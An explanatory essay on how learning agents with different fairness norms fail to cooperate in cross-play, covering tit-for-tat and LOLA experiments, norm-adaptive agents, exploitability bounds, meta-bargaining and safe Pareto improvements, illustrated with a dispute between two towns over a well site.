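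Researchers often test such agents in self-play, where both partners come from the same training run. These partners have adapted to each other over many rounds, so self-play can't show how either would perform with an unfamiliar partner. Stastny and colleagues therefore also used cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs. This is similar to how negotiating programs that were trained separately would meet.

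### Four games

Two of the four games have one obvious way to cooperate. One is the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

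In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take every coin they can, they average about 0 points, so they do best together when each leaves the other's coins alone.

The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is the towns' choice between Brook (4, 1) and Summit (2, 2), repeated many times. Neither player can gain by cheating here, so the only danger is failing to coordinate.

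Stastny and colleagues designed the last game, the asymmetric Coin Game, to include both temptation and disagreement. Two coins appear at once. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it at the same moment, while only the player whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can take it. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff, but one player benefits more than the other. A player who cares about equality would therefore sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a Disagreement coin without retaliating.

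### A norm with a test and a punishment

For these experiments, Stastny and colleagues define a norm by the policies that comply with it, tests for detecting deviations, and policies for punishing them. Formally, N = (Π₁ᴺ, Π₂ᴺ, p₁, p₂, Π₁ᵖ, Π₂ᵖ). For each player i, Πᵢᴺ is the set of compliant policies and Πᵢᵖ is the set of punishment policies. The test pᵢ takes the history so far and returns "true" if it detects a deviation. A player's policy is compatible with the norm if it follows a compliant policy whenever the test returns "false" and a punishment policy whenever it returns "true".

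In the repeated well game, one norm is that each town always chooses Brook, even if the other chooses Summit. Here, sticking to Brook is also the punishment, because it leaves the town that chose Summit without water. Always choosing Summit works just as well as a norm. Repeated games usually have many such norms, because patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes by punishing departures from them.

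Under this definition, agents can also disagree about more than how to divide the gains. Two agents could favour the same outcome but differ over what counts as a deviation, or how harshly to punish it.

### Tit-for-tat with a chosen welfare function

Tit-for-tat is a simple strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. It is harder to apply in the Coin Game, where no single move is labelled "defect". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, solved this by looking at how much the partner gains from its moves. They called their method approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Stastny and colleagues generalised it so that the designer can choose any welfare function w:

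1. Train a pair of cooperative policies together to maximise w. (Lerer and Peysakhovich always maximised the sum of the payoffs.)
2. Train a punishment policy. In the original method this is a selfish policy, but Stastny and colleagues used one that minimises the partner's reward.
3. During play, follow the cooperative policy and calculate the partner's "debit" at each step. This is how much more the partner gains from its actual action than from the action that the cooperative policy prescribes.
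4. Add up the debits. When the total passes a threshold, punish for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then return to cooperation.

Suppose the threshold is 2 points and the agent aims to make a cheating partner lose at least 1.5 times what it gained. A partner that takes three wrong-coloured coins has a debit of 3, so the agent punishes it until it has lost at least 4.5 points. The threshold allows for small errors, and the agent doesn't punish a partner for taking an unexpected route to the right coin.

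Lerer and Peysakhovich compared their tolerant tit-for-tat method with a "grim" strategy that defects permanently after any unexpected action. In the Coin Game, two grim agents averaged 2 points each, while two tit-for-tat agents averaged 63, close to the 68 of agents that always cooperated. Tit-for-tat also offered some protection against constant defectors. A tit-for-tat agent facing one scored 16 points less than if it had defected too, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 points less.

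Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the gains in the same way. They recognised that without this assumption, agents would have to agree on how to cooperate and how to split the gains, but they left that problem unsolved. They also pointed out that a designer could replace the sum of payoffs with another objective. Two designers working independently may choose different objectives.

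Stastny and colleagues trained some agents on the utilitarian function and others on an inequity-averse function:

w(π) = V₁(π) + V₂(π) − β · E|e₁ − e₂|

Here e₁ and e₂ are running totals of each player's rewards, with older rewards counting for less. E is the expected value, and β sets how heavily the function penalises inequality. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of the study, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues say they chose these two functions largely because standard learning methods can optimise them, and did not consider them especially compelling as principles.

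### Learning that takes the partner's learning into account

Nobody chooses a welfare function in the other training method, LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) developed in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Each agent maximises its own reward but takes into account that its partner is learning too.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers, or parameters, that determine the two agents' policies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as though θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change its partner is about to make. If the partner is an ordinary learner with step size η, then Δθ₂ = η∇θ₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), the direction that most quickly increases the partner's own payoff. For small steps,

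V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇θ₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to θ₁. In the last term they count only the effect of θ₁ on Δθ₂, which gives the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇θ₁V₁ + δη(∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂,

where δ is the agent's own step size. Without the last term, this would be ordinary learning. The last term combines how much agent 1 would benefit from a change in its partner's policy with how agent 1 can influence that change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 benefits if its partner cooperates more, and the partner learns to cooperate more if agent 1 rewards cooperation. The extra term therefore pushes agent 1 towards reciprocity.

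In 50 training runs on the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. They averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while ordinary learners averaged −1.98. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour. The share fell to about 60% when they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

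### From self-play to cross-play

The four games have different payoffs, and no single welfare function can measure success without favouring one side of the disagreement. Stastny and colleagues therefore give each pair of policies the benefit of the doubt:

score(π) = max over w in W of [w(π) − w(πᵈ)] / [max w − w(πᵈ)]

W is the set of welfare functions in the experiment, πᵈ is what happens when cooperation fails, and max w is the highest value w can take. In the well game, always choosing Summit gives a total of 4 out of a possible 5, so it gets 0.8 under the utilitarian function. Under the inequity-averse function it gets 1, if the penalty for inequality is heavy enough. The score is the higher of the two, 1. Choosing different sites every time scores 0.

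In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than in self-play when they shared a welfare function, and much worse when they didn't.

The earlier draft gives average payoffs for tit-for-tat agents in the well game, over 40 training runs:

| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
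| Both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Separate training cost the utilitarian agents very little, so the failure in the last row comes almost entirely from the difference in norms.

LOLA agents also did worse with partners from other training runs, although nobody had given them a principle of fairness. They averaged 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play but only 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play, about half as much. In self-play, most pairs settled on always choosing Brook, always choosing Summit or alternating between the two, which are the best outcomes under the utilitarian, inequity-averse and Nash welfare functions. Each outcome is efficient, but which one a pair reached varied from run to run. A developer could therefore deploy an agent with a definite norm without having chosen the norm or knowing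 what it is.

The LOLA results from the asymmetric Coin Game are much weaker evidence, because nearly all the agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour. Stastny and colleagues labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome as "utilitarian", and unsurprisingly found little extra failure between the two groups. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins competently, along with tit-for-tat runs in the well game that aimed for the utilitarian outcome but reached the egalitarian one. That makes sense for isolating the effect of different norms, but a developer may not notice that an agent has learned the wrong norm.

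### Why the agents stay stuck

Tit-for-tat agents have no way to respond to a partner that follows a different reasonable norm. Suppose Ashby's agent is utilitarian and Thorpe's is inequity-averse. Ashby's agent chooses Brook and expects Thorpe's to do the same, which would give Thorpe 1 unit. Thorpe's agent instead chooses Summit and gets nothing. Its debit is 0 − 1 = −1, so Ashby's agent finds no cheating to punish and keeps choosing Brook. Thorpe's agent makes the equivalent calculation and keeps choosing Summit. Both correctly conclude that the other isn't cheating, but each can only cooperate according to its own norm or punish, and neither response helps them agree.

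In the asymmetric Coin Game, an agent may also mistake a different norm for cheating. If an inequity-averse agent takes a Disagreement coin as compensation, it gains something a utilitarian policy would not have given it. Its utilitarian partner therefore records a positive debit and eventually punishes it, for example by waiting so that neither can collect the Cooperation coin. Stastny and colleagues found that agents did classify some of their partners' actions as defection even though they served an impartial welfare function.

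Harsher punishments can make this much worse. Stastny and colleagues consider a class of repeated bargaining problems in which each agent permanently holds down its partner's payoff after any deviation. Such policies can be optimal for agents that share a norm, but if their norms differ, each will eventually see the other deviate. Stastny and colleagues prove that from some point on, neither agent gets more than it could get from a partner deliberately trying to hurt it.

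### A mismatch that matters in only one direction

The table gives cross-play scores for tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. Agents marked "either" can follow both norms, using a method described below.

| Row player's norm | Column player: utilitarian | Column player: inequity-averse | Column player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
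| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian row player and an inequity-averse column player scored only 0.12, but the score was 0.92 when the norms were swapped. Stastny and colleagues don't explain this difference or say which player gets more from the Cooperation coin, but the game's design may explain it.

Suppose the Cooperation coin favours the row player. In the pairing that scored 0.12, the favoured player is utilitarian and expects both players to always take the Cooperation coin. The disadvantaged player is inequity-averse and takes Disagreement coins to make up the difference. Each wants more than the other's norm allows, which leads to punishment. In the pairing that scored 0.92, the favoured player would let its partner take some Disagreement coins, but the partner is utilitarian and leaves them alone, so they can keep sharing Cooperation coins and neither has a reason to punish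 the other.

If this is right, a mismatch does the most damage in this game when each agent's norm favours that agent. In the well game, however, tit-for-tat agents with different norms got nothing regardless of which player held which norm, as did the two councils when they switched principles.

Different norms don't explain all the variation in the table. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, less than the 0.92 of the more successful mismatched pair. Imperfect training or false accusations of cheating could account for this. Stastny and colleagues had already simplified how they calculated debits because long simulations made the estimates so noisy that agents punished innocent partners. They report no standard errors for these scores, so small differences between cells may be due to chance.

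### Agents that can change norms

Stastny and colleagues' solution is a norm-adaptive policy, which has a set of at least two norms and a function that selects one of them after each possible history. The agent then acts as a policy compatible with the selected norm would. Every norm in the set must be selected after some history, so an agent that could follow two norms but never switches does not qualify.

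Their version of tit-for-tat takes a list of welfare functions instead of just one:

1. Start with one welfare function from the list, chosen at random or by preference.
2. Check whether the partner is merely following a different welfare function. If so, choose again from the list.
3. If the partner is really defecting, punish it as in ordinary tit-for-tat.

The order of the checks prevents the agent from punishing a partner for having a different norm.

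Suppose both agents accept the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions, and each picks one at random until their choices match. Each attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of success, so they need two attempts on average. With the same ten norms on both lists they would need ten, and if their lists of ten had only one norm in common, they would need a hundred. Each failed attempt delays cooperation. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent with a long list should favour the norms its partner is most likely to hold.

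In the well game, these agents came close to the best available outcomes and failed to coordinate only when their two lists had no norm in common. The asymmetric Coin Game was harder. When a flexible column player that accepted either norm replaced the inequity-averse one in the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69, still below the 0.82 of two utilitarian agents. Making the row player flexible instead raised the score to 0.91. Flexibility didn't help in the mismatched pairing that already scored 0.92, where the score was slightly lower, at 0.85, with a flexible row player.

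Agents that can communicate may not need trial and error. In the earlier draft, each agent announces the welfare functions it accepts, and the pair follows one drawn at random from those they share. If they share none, each falls back on a default policy. When both agents accept both norms in the well game, they average 3 and 1.5 units, the same as with a fair coin. However, the agents must first agree on how to make the draw, which is another bargaining problem because each wants better odds for its favourite. A flexible agent can also end up following whatever norm a stubborn partner insists on.

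The experiments leave out several difficulties that real developers would face. They have only two players, and each agent knows its partner's rewards and has an accurate model of the game. Companies may use different simulators and have reasons to misrepresent what they want. People write the list of norms and the procedure for switching between them, so an agent can't recognise a norm its designers didn't think of. The method also doesn't cover disagreements about facts or beliefs, which an agent could mistake for a difference in norms. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use, perhaps by comparing the axioms behind the bargaining solutions, but they did not test this.

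### Later work on learning and fairness

Much of the later research improves cooperation among agents that share a principle or have none. The successors to LOLA include *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) and *LOQA* (2024). The 2022 paper credits LOLA with showing that self-interested agents can learn socially optimal behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the welfare functions all favour mutual cooperation in that game, so success there doesn't show that agents can choose between competing forms of cooperation.

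Sharing a principle may not be enough when the players' circumstances differ. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that lose reward whenever their earnings differ from other agents'. In one example, one of two prisoners gets five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, one serves 1 year and the other serves 6. An agent that compares only the years served would treat this as unfair, although both prisoners behaved identically.

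This mistake can reward bad behaviour. Demir and colleagues tested it in Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam. Half the agents earned 0.5 points per apple and the others earned 1.5. Under one method for encouraging equality, the low earners targeted the high earners, because removing them narrowed the gap. Under another, the low earners stopped moving.

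Demir and colleagues instead compared agents by how well each was doing within its own range of rewards. By this measure, mutual cooperation in the prison example scores 0.67 for both. They also adjusted how much weight different agents gave to fairness and let agents rely on local information. With these changes, agents in the unequal version of the Coin Game learned to collect only their own coins, and the low earners in Harvest no longer singled out the high earners.

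Measuring each agent against its own range is similar to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. This is reasonable, but so is equalizing raw rewards when they are something like litres of water. Demir and colleagues trained agents that all used the same method, so their results don't show what would happen if an agent that compares raw rewards met one that compares relative success.

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, gave every agent in a group the same principle, to improve the position of whoever is worst off. Four agents gathered berries that not all of them could reach, and could throw berries to each other. An agent received a bonus of 0.4 for improving the lowest level of well-being and a penalty of the same size for passing up a chance to do so. A behaviour counted as a norm once 90% of the agents had adopted it.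 Groups with the principle developed fairer norms than groups without it, and those norms left the worst-off agent better off. This works if one designer controls the whole group, but the experiment did not include agents with a rival principle.

Groups can also treat people differently under a shared norm. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided agents into a majority and a minority and had them choose whether to help others at a loss to themselves. A norm determined who gained or lost a good reputation, and its rules could differ for help within a group and help between groups. Of the 256 possible norms, some led to fair cooperation and others to cooperation that favoured one group. If the majority refused to help, the minority stopped helping too, but the minority's refusal did not make the majority stop. Learning agents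 reached fair cooperation under a narrower range of norms than the mathematical analysis of stable strategies had suggested.

Smit and Santos also describe a 2023 model by Kessinger and colleagues that is closer to normative disagreement, because different groups can judge behaviour by different norms. Cooperation in that model depended on how often members of different groups met, and could collapse if information about reputations stayed within each group.

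Other researchers choose a single bargaining rule in advance. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses the Nash rule as the standard for AI agents that allocate resources. An explicit standard is useful partly because a model trained to imitate past agreements also learns their biases and inequalities of power. But parties can also disagree about the Nash rule itself.

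Even modest differences between fairness rules can change what an agent asks for. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of two agents dividing a pie, where one is risk-averse and its payoff is the square root of its share. The other agent gets 67% of the pie under the Nash rule and 62% under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Designers also usually don't state what each agent gets if cooperation fails. Two companies that both adopt the Nash rule but assume different fallbacks could therefore train agents that make incompatible demands.

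Agents with different preferences can also adapt to each other without anyone choosing a rule. Demir and colleagues cite a study by Köster and colleagues, who found start-up and free-rider problems among such agents. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) examines a more abstract version, in which each agent sees some of the others' current positions and repeatedly moves towards what it prefers while staying close to a reference point. This process combines the agents' preferences without anyone specifying how much weight each should get. If the agents reach agreement, we still need to work out whose preferences it reflects.

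## Can an agent accept other norms without being exploited?

An agent that accepts several norms avoids many impasses, but it ends up following whichever norm a less flexible partner insists on. Suppose each council in the well dispute can be rigid, applying only for the site that its own norm favours, or flexible, accepting either site. A flexible council gives way to a rigid one, and two flexible councils toss a fair coin. Ashby's norm favours Brook and Thorpe's favours Summit. The average amounts of water, with Ashby's first, are then:

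| | Thorpe flexible | Thorpe rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Ashby rigid | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A council does best to be rigid if it expects the other to be flexible, and flexible if it expects the other to be rigid. Each therefore gains by convincing the other that it will never give way. If both succeed, neither town gets any water.

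Stastny and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between exploitability and robustness, meaning the ability to cooperate with many kinds of partner. They also suggest that when an agent adds norms to its list, both parties end up at least as well off. That is true if the partner is rigid, but if the partner is flexible, Ashby's supply falls from 4 units to 3 when Ashby becomes flexible too.

Partial flexibility has the same problem. Two agents that accept both norms and pick at random with equal odds until their choices match need two attempts on average and reach each site half the time. If Ashby's agent picks Brook 90% of the time while Thorpe's still picks with equal odds, they still need two attempts on average but end up at Brook 90% of the time. If each picks its own norm's site 90% of the time, neither gains an advantage and they need between five and six attempts on average.

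### A limit on what unexploitable agents can get

Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on how well two agents with different norms can do if neither is exploitable. Let a = (a₁, a₂) be the pair of policies that player 1's norm recommends, and b = (b₁, b₂) the pair that player 2's norm recommends. Assume both pairs are Nash equilibria. In cross-play, player 1 follows a₁ and player 2 follows b₂.

Since b is an equilibrium, player 1 cannot gain by switching from b₁ to a₁ while player 2 follows b₂:

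V₁(a₁, b₂) ≤ V₁(b).

Since a is an equilibrium, player 2 cannot gain by switching from a₂ to b₂ while player 1 follows a₁:

V₂(a₁, b₂) ≤ V₂(a).

In other words, each player gets at most what it would have got under its partner's norm. So Ashby gets at most 2 units and Thorpe at most 1. The towns could average exactly these amounts by building at Brook a third of the time, at Summit a third of the time and nowhere the other third.

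A fair coin gives both towns more than this (3 and 1.5), so an agent can gain by lying about its norms. Suppose the towns' agents toss a coin whenever their norms differ, and choose Brook when both are utilitarian. If Thorpe's agent is utilitarian, it gets 1 unit by being honest and an average of 1.5 by pretending to be egalitarian, because the lie leads to a coin toss. Always choosing Brook is then no longer an equilibrium between two utilitarian agents.

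Stastny and colleagues state a stronger bound, in which each player gets at most the smaller of its payoffs under the two norms. The two versions are equivalent if each player holds the norm that favours that player, because its partner's norm then gives it the smaller payoff. Otherwise the stronger version can fail, as it does if we switch the towns' norms.

Suppose Ashby's agent is egalitarian. It starts at Summit, but if Thorpe chooses Brook, it moves to Brook and stays there. Thorpe's agent is utilitarian and always chooses Brook. Each policy is part of an equilibrium. Neither agent can gain by changing its policy when Ashby's agent meets one that always chooses Summit, or when two agents that always choose Brook meet. When Ashby's agent meets Thorpe's, the towns fail to agree in the first round and then build at Brook in every later one. If each round counts for 4% less than the one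 before, as in most of the experiments, Ashby averages 3.84 units and Thorpe 0.96. Ashby's average violates the stronger bound, which would limit it to 2, but satisfies the bound derived above, which limits it to 4.

The tradeoff is therefore harshest when each party's norm favours itself, which is also the usual pattern among people.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

An agent can safely compromise with a norm it considers unfair if its partner gains nothing by holding that norm. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* develops this idea with an example in which two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One program offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the other, provided its partner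 always cooperates. The partner would then get 9 points, and the program making the offer would get 14.

Accepting gives the partner 9 points instead of 8, but other programs that read its code would then have no reason to offer it anything better. Yudkowsky therefore recommends refusing. Suppose instead that the program making the offer sincerely thinks 11 points for its partner and 13 for itself is fair. The partner should still refuse, because accepting would reward agents for skewing their ideas of fairness. But it can accept a deal worth 10 to itself and 11 to the other program, because the other program then gets less than the 12 points it could have had. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one.

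The same principle can guide the response to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose two people can share $20 if they agree and otherwise get nothing. The responder thinks $10 each is fair, but the proposer asks for $15. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer gets 15p dollars on average, which is less than the fair $10 if p is below 2/3. With a 66% chance of acceptance, the proposer averages $9.90 and the responder $3.30. More generally, p should be just below the proposer's fair gain divided by the gain it asks for.

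The responder doesn't have to judge whether the proposer is sincere, since neither a bluffer nor an honest person gains by asking for more. But honest people who disagree do lose money. The table shows how much they lose when the responder thinks $10 each is fair and the proposer honestly thinks it deserves more. The real acceptance rates would be very slightly lower than those shown.

| Proposer asks for | Chance of acceptance | Average for proposer, responder | Average loss |
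|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | 91% | $10.00, $8.18 | $1.82 |
| $12 | 83% | $10.00, $6.67 | $3.33 |
| $15 | 67% | $10.00, $3.33 | $6.67 |

A small disagreement wastes 9% of the money and a large one wastes a third. In every row, the responder falls further short of the share it considers fair than the proposer does.

Agents can waste less if they compare their ideas of fairness before settling. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested giving each party the share that the other considers fair for it. If the proposer thinks a fair split is $12 for itself and $8 for the responder, and the responder thinks an even split is fair, the proposer gets $10 and the responder gets $8. Together they lose only $2, the amount by which their claims exceed $20. The towns would get 2 and 1, which is exactly the limit for unexploitable agents.

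Another commenter objected that neither party's payoff would then depend on its own claim, so someone could claim the whole $20 and leave the other with nothing, at no cost to themselves. Yudkowsky's version avoids this with a list of acceptable deals, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each successive deal is more unfair to the agent that makes the list but also gives its partner less, so the partner loses by insisting on a more skewed deal. The penalty can be small, and the smaller it is, the less two honest parties lose.

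Yudkowsky also warns that an agent must consider the other side's alternatives. Suppose the proposer can make the $15 demand to three people in turn, stopping when one accepts. If each would accept two times in three, the chance of a deal is 96% and the proposer expects $14.44. To keep that below $10, each person would have to accept less than 31% of the time. They would also need to know how many others the proposer could ask.

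### When many outcomes are fair

Yudkowsky assumes that each agent has one fair outcome in mind. Garrabrant, in *Cooperative Oracles*, generalises the idea to any number of players, each with a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. (A player may be perfectly happy to exploit others.) The procedure has two steps:

1. Find the outcomes that belong to every player's set.
2. Choose one that is Pareto-optimal among these.

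To guarantee that the sets overlap, whatever the other players do, each player must have at least one response that leaves it unexploited. These responses must also form a convex set (any mixture of two acceptable responses is acceptable) and must not jump as the others change their behaviour. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the sets share a suitable outcome.

Garrabrant illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, their expected payoffs are

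u₁ = 2q − p and u₂ = 2p − q.

Suppose each player objects only if the other gets more than it does. Player 1 then accepts any outcome with p ≤ q, and player 2 accepts any with q ≤ p. The only outcomes acceptable to both have p = q, and the best of these is full cooperation, which gives each player 1 point.

Now suppose each thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give it 1.1 points and the other 0.8. For each point by which it falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome if

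u₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u₁),

and player 2 applies the same test with the payoffs swapped. The best outcome that passes both tests has equal payoffs. Setting u₁ = u₂ = u gives u = 0.69 + 0.1u, so each player gets about 0.77. They would have got 0.8 if each had received what the other considered fair, so the penalty for unfairness costs each of them about 0.03. The disagreement itself costs each 0.2 compared with full cooperation.

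Garrabrant's procedure has trouble with pushovers. Suppose player 1 still accepts any outcome with p ≤ q, but player 2 accepts any outcome in which player 2 itself always cooperates. The outcomes both accept then have q = 1 and any value of p. Player 1 would like p to be 0 and player 2 would like it to be 1, so every value is Pareto-optimal. The procedure chooses arbitrarily among such outcomes, so it doesn't determine p.

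### Bargaining over the bargaining rule

These methods waste some of the available gains to discourage unfair claims. Agents can instead bargain over which rule to use, which economists call meta-bargaining. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) credits Eric van Damme with introducing the model.

In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986), two parties each name a bargaining rule. If the rules give different outcomes, neither party can get more than its own rule gave it. The parties then apply their rules again to the remaining outcomes, and repeat this until the results converge.

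Take the well dispute with a third site, Cliff, that would give Ashby 6 units and Thorpe none. The Nash rule gives Ashby 3 units and Thorpe 1.5 on average, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives them 3.6 and 1.2. Ashby names Kalai-Smorodinsky and Thorpe names Nash, which caps Ashby's supply at 3.6 and Thorpe's at 1.5. Under these caps the Nash rule still gives 3 and 1.5, but Kalai-Smorodinsky gives Ashby only 3.27, because it depends on the most that each town could get. In the next round it gives Ashby 3.13, and Ashby's claim keeps falling towards 3.

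The caps remove only outcomes that the Nash rule would not have chosen. Because the rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, its recommendation doesn't change. A party that names the rule can therefore secure the Nash payoff, and its opponent can do no better than accept the rest.

Van Damme proved that only the Nash rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining game of this kind. The parties could name only rules that are Pareto-optimal, symmetric, invariant to rescaling and risk-sensitive (a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent). The utilitarian and egalitarian rules fail the invariance condition, so Van Damme's result doesn't cover the towns' main dispute. In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, Trockel (2002) obtained the Nash rule from a different game that allows every bargaining rule and any number of players.

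The winning rule depends on the mechanism, so these results don't show that rational parties should settle on the Nash rule. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2003) describes how Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's mechanism so that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule wins instead. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's mechanism so that the egalitarian rule wins. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's mechanism doesn't always produce a Pareto-optimal outcome and proposed a modified version in which the Nash rule still wins.

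Other mechanisms raise the fallback, which is what the parties get if they fail to agree, instead of limiting the claims. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) proposes the Minimal Agreement Procedure, which improves the fallback at each stage. In the limit, the fallback becomes Pareto-optimal.

Suppose the new fallback gives each town the smaller of the two amounts proposed for it. With Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, that is 3 units for Ashby and 1.2 for Thorpe. Both rules then recommend giving each town half of the most it could still gain, which brings them to 3.3 and 1.35. Ashby would prefer this procedure, and Thorpe would prefer van Damme's, which gives it 1.5.

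Raising the fallback can also reward rigidity. Suppose the choice is again between the two original sites, with Ashby utilitarian and Thorpe egalitarian. Taking the smaller amount for each town gives a fallback of 2 for Ashby and 1 for Thorpe. The utilitarian rule ignores the fallback and still recommends Brook. The egalitarian rule measures gains from the new fallback, so its recommendation for Ashby rises from 2 to 2.67. It reaches 3.11 after another stage and keeps rising towards the 4 units Ashby would get at Brook. The towns waste nothing, but Thorpe makes all the concessions because only its rule responds to the fallback.

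### Making failure less costly

Parties may be able to improve their prospects without settling which norm to use. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they play a game that leaves nobody worse off, however they would otherwise have played. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in 2022. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two countries that are about to fight over some territory. Instead of fighting, they could hold a lottery that gives each country the same chance of winning the territory as it would have had in the war.

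Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct safe Pareto improvements with token games. The players choose tokens, which have no effect of their own, and commit in advance to what they will do after each pair of tokens. In one version of Chicken, each player can dare or swerve, and player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 points to player 1 and none to player 2. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so we can assume it never concedes.

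| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 chooses the "dare" token and player 2 the "swerve" token, player 2 concedes and receives 3 of player 1's 8 points, leaving player 1 with 5. The other outcomes work similarly, except that two "dare" tokens lead to a lottery between a real crash and both swerving.

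Each payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which gambles a player prefers, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve in both games. If they therefore make the same choices, the token game leaves nobody worse off and at least one player better off, even if they disagree about who would have swerved.

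The players keep the lottery that can end in a crash because, if daring carried no risk, both would dare more often, and they would have changed the game they were trying to improve.

Token games depend on strong assumptions. The players must be able to make binding commitments together, and must never choose an action that is always worse than another. They must also play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and units. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this last assumption formally and considers commitments that others can verify afterwards. The assumption is plausible for careful reasoners, but people often respond to labels, as when they coordinate on a focal point.

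The method fails in the well dispute because Brook and Summit are both Pareto-optimal, so a safe improvement must leave both towns' payoffs at both sites unchanged. Ashby's payoffs must stay at 4 and 2. The only formula of the form mv + b that does this is v itself, so Ashby's payoff when the towns fail to agree must also stay at 0. The same is true of Thorpe. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that letting players commit to destroy some of their own payoff makes improvements possible in some games, but it doesn't help here.

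Payments do help. Suppose the towns can pipe water to each other. They could then use this token game:

- If both choose the Brook token, they build at Brook as before and get 4 and 1.
- If both choose the Summit token, they build at Brook and Ashby pipes 1 unit to Thorpe. They get 3 and 2.
- If their tokens differ, they build at Brook with a probability of 2/5, and all 5 units go to Ashby. They get 2 and 0 on average.

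Ashby's payoff changes from v to 0.5v + 2, and Thorpe's stays the same in every case. No token game with payments can help Thorpe here. Thorpe's payoff of 1 at Brook must stay the same because Brook already gives the largest total, so any formula that raised Thorpe's payoff of 0 would lower its payoff of 2. A safe improvement can therefore give all the benefit to one side, and a council that cares about relative shares might reject it.

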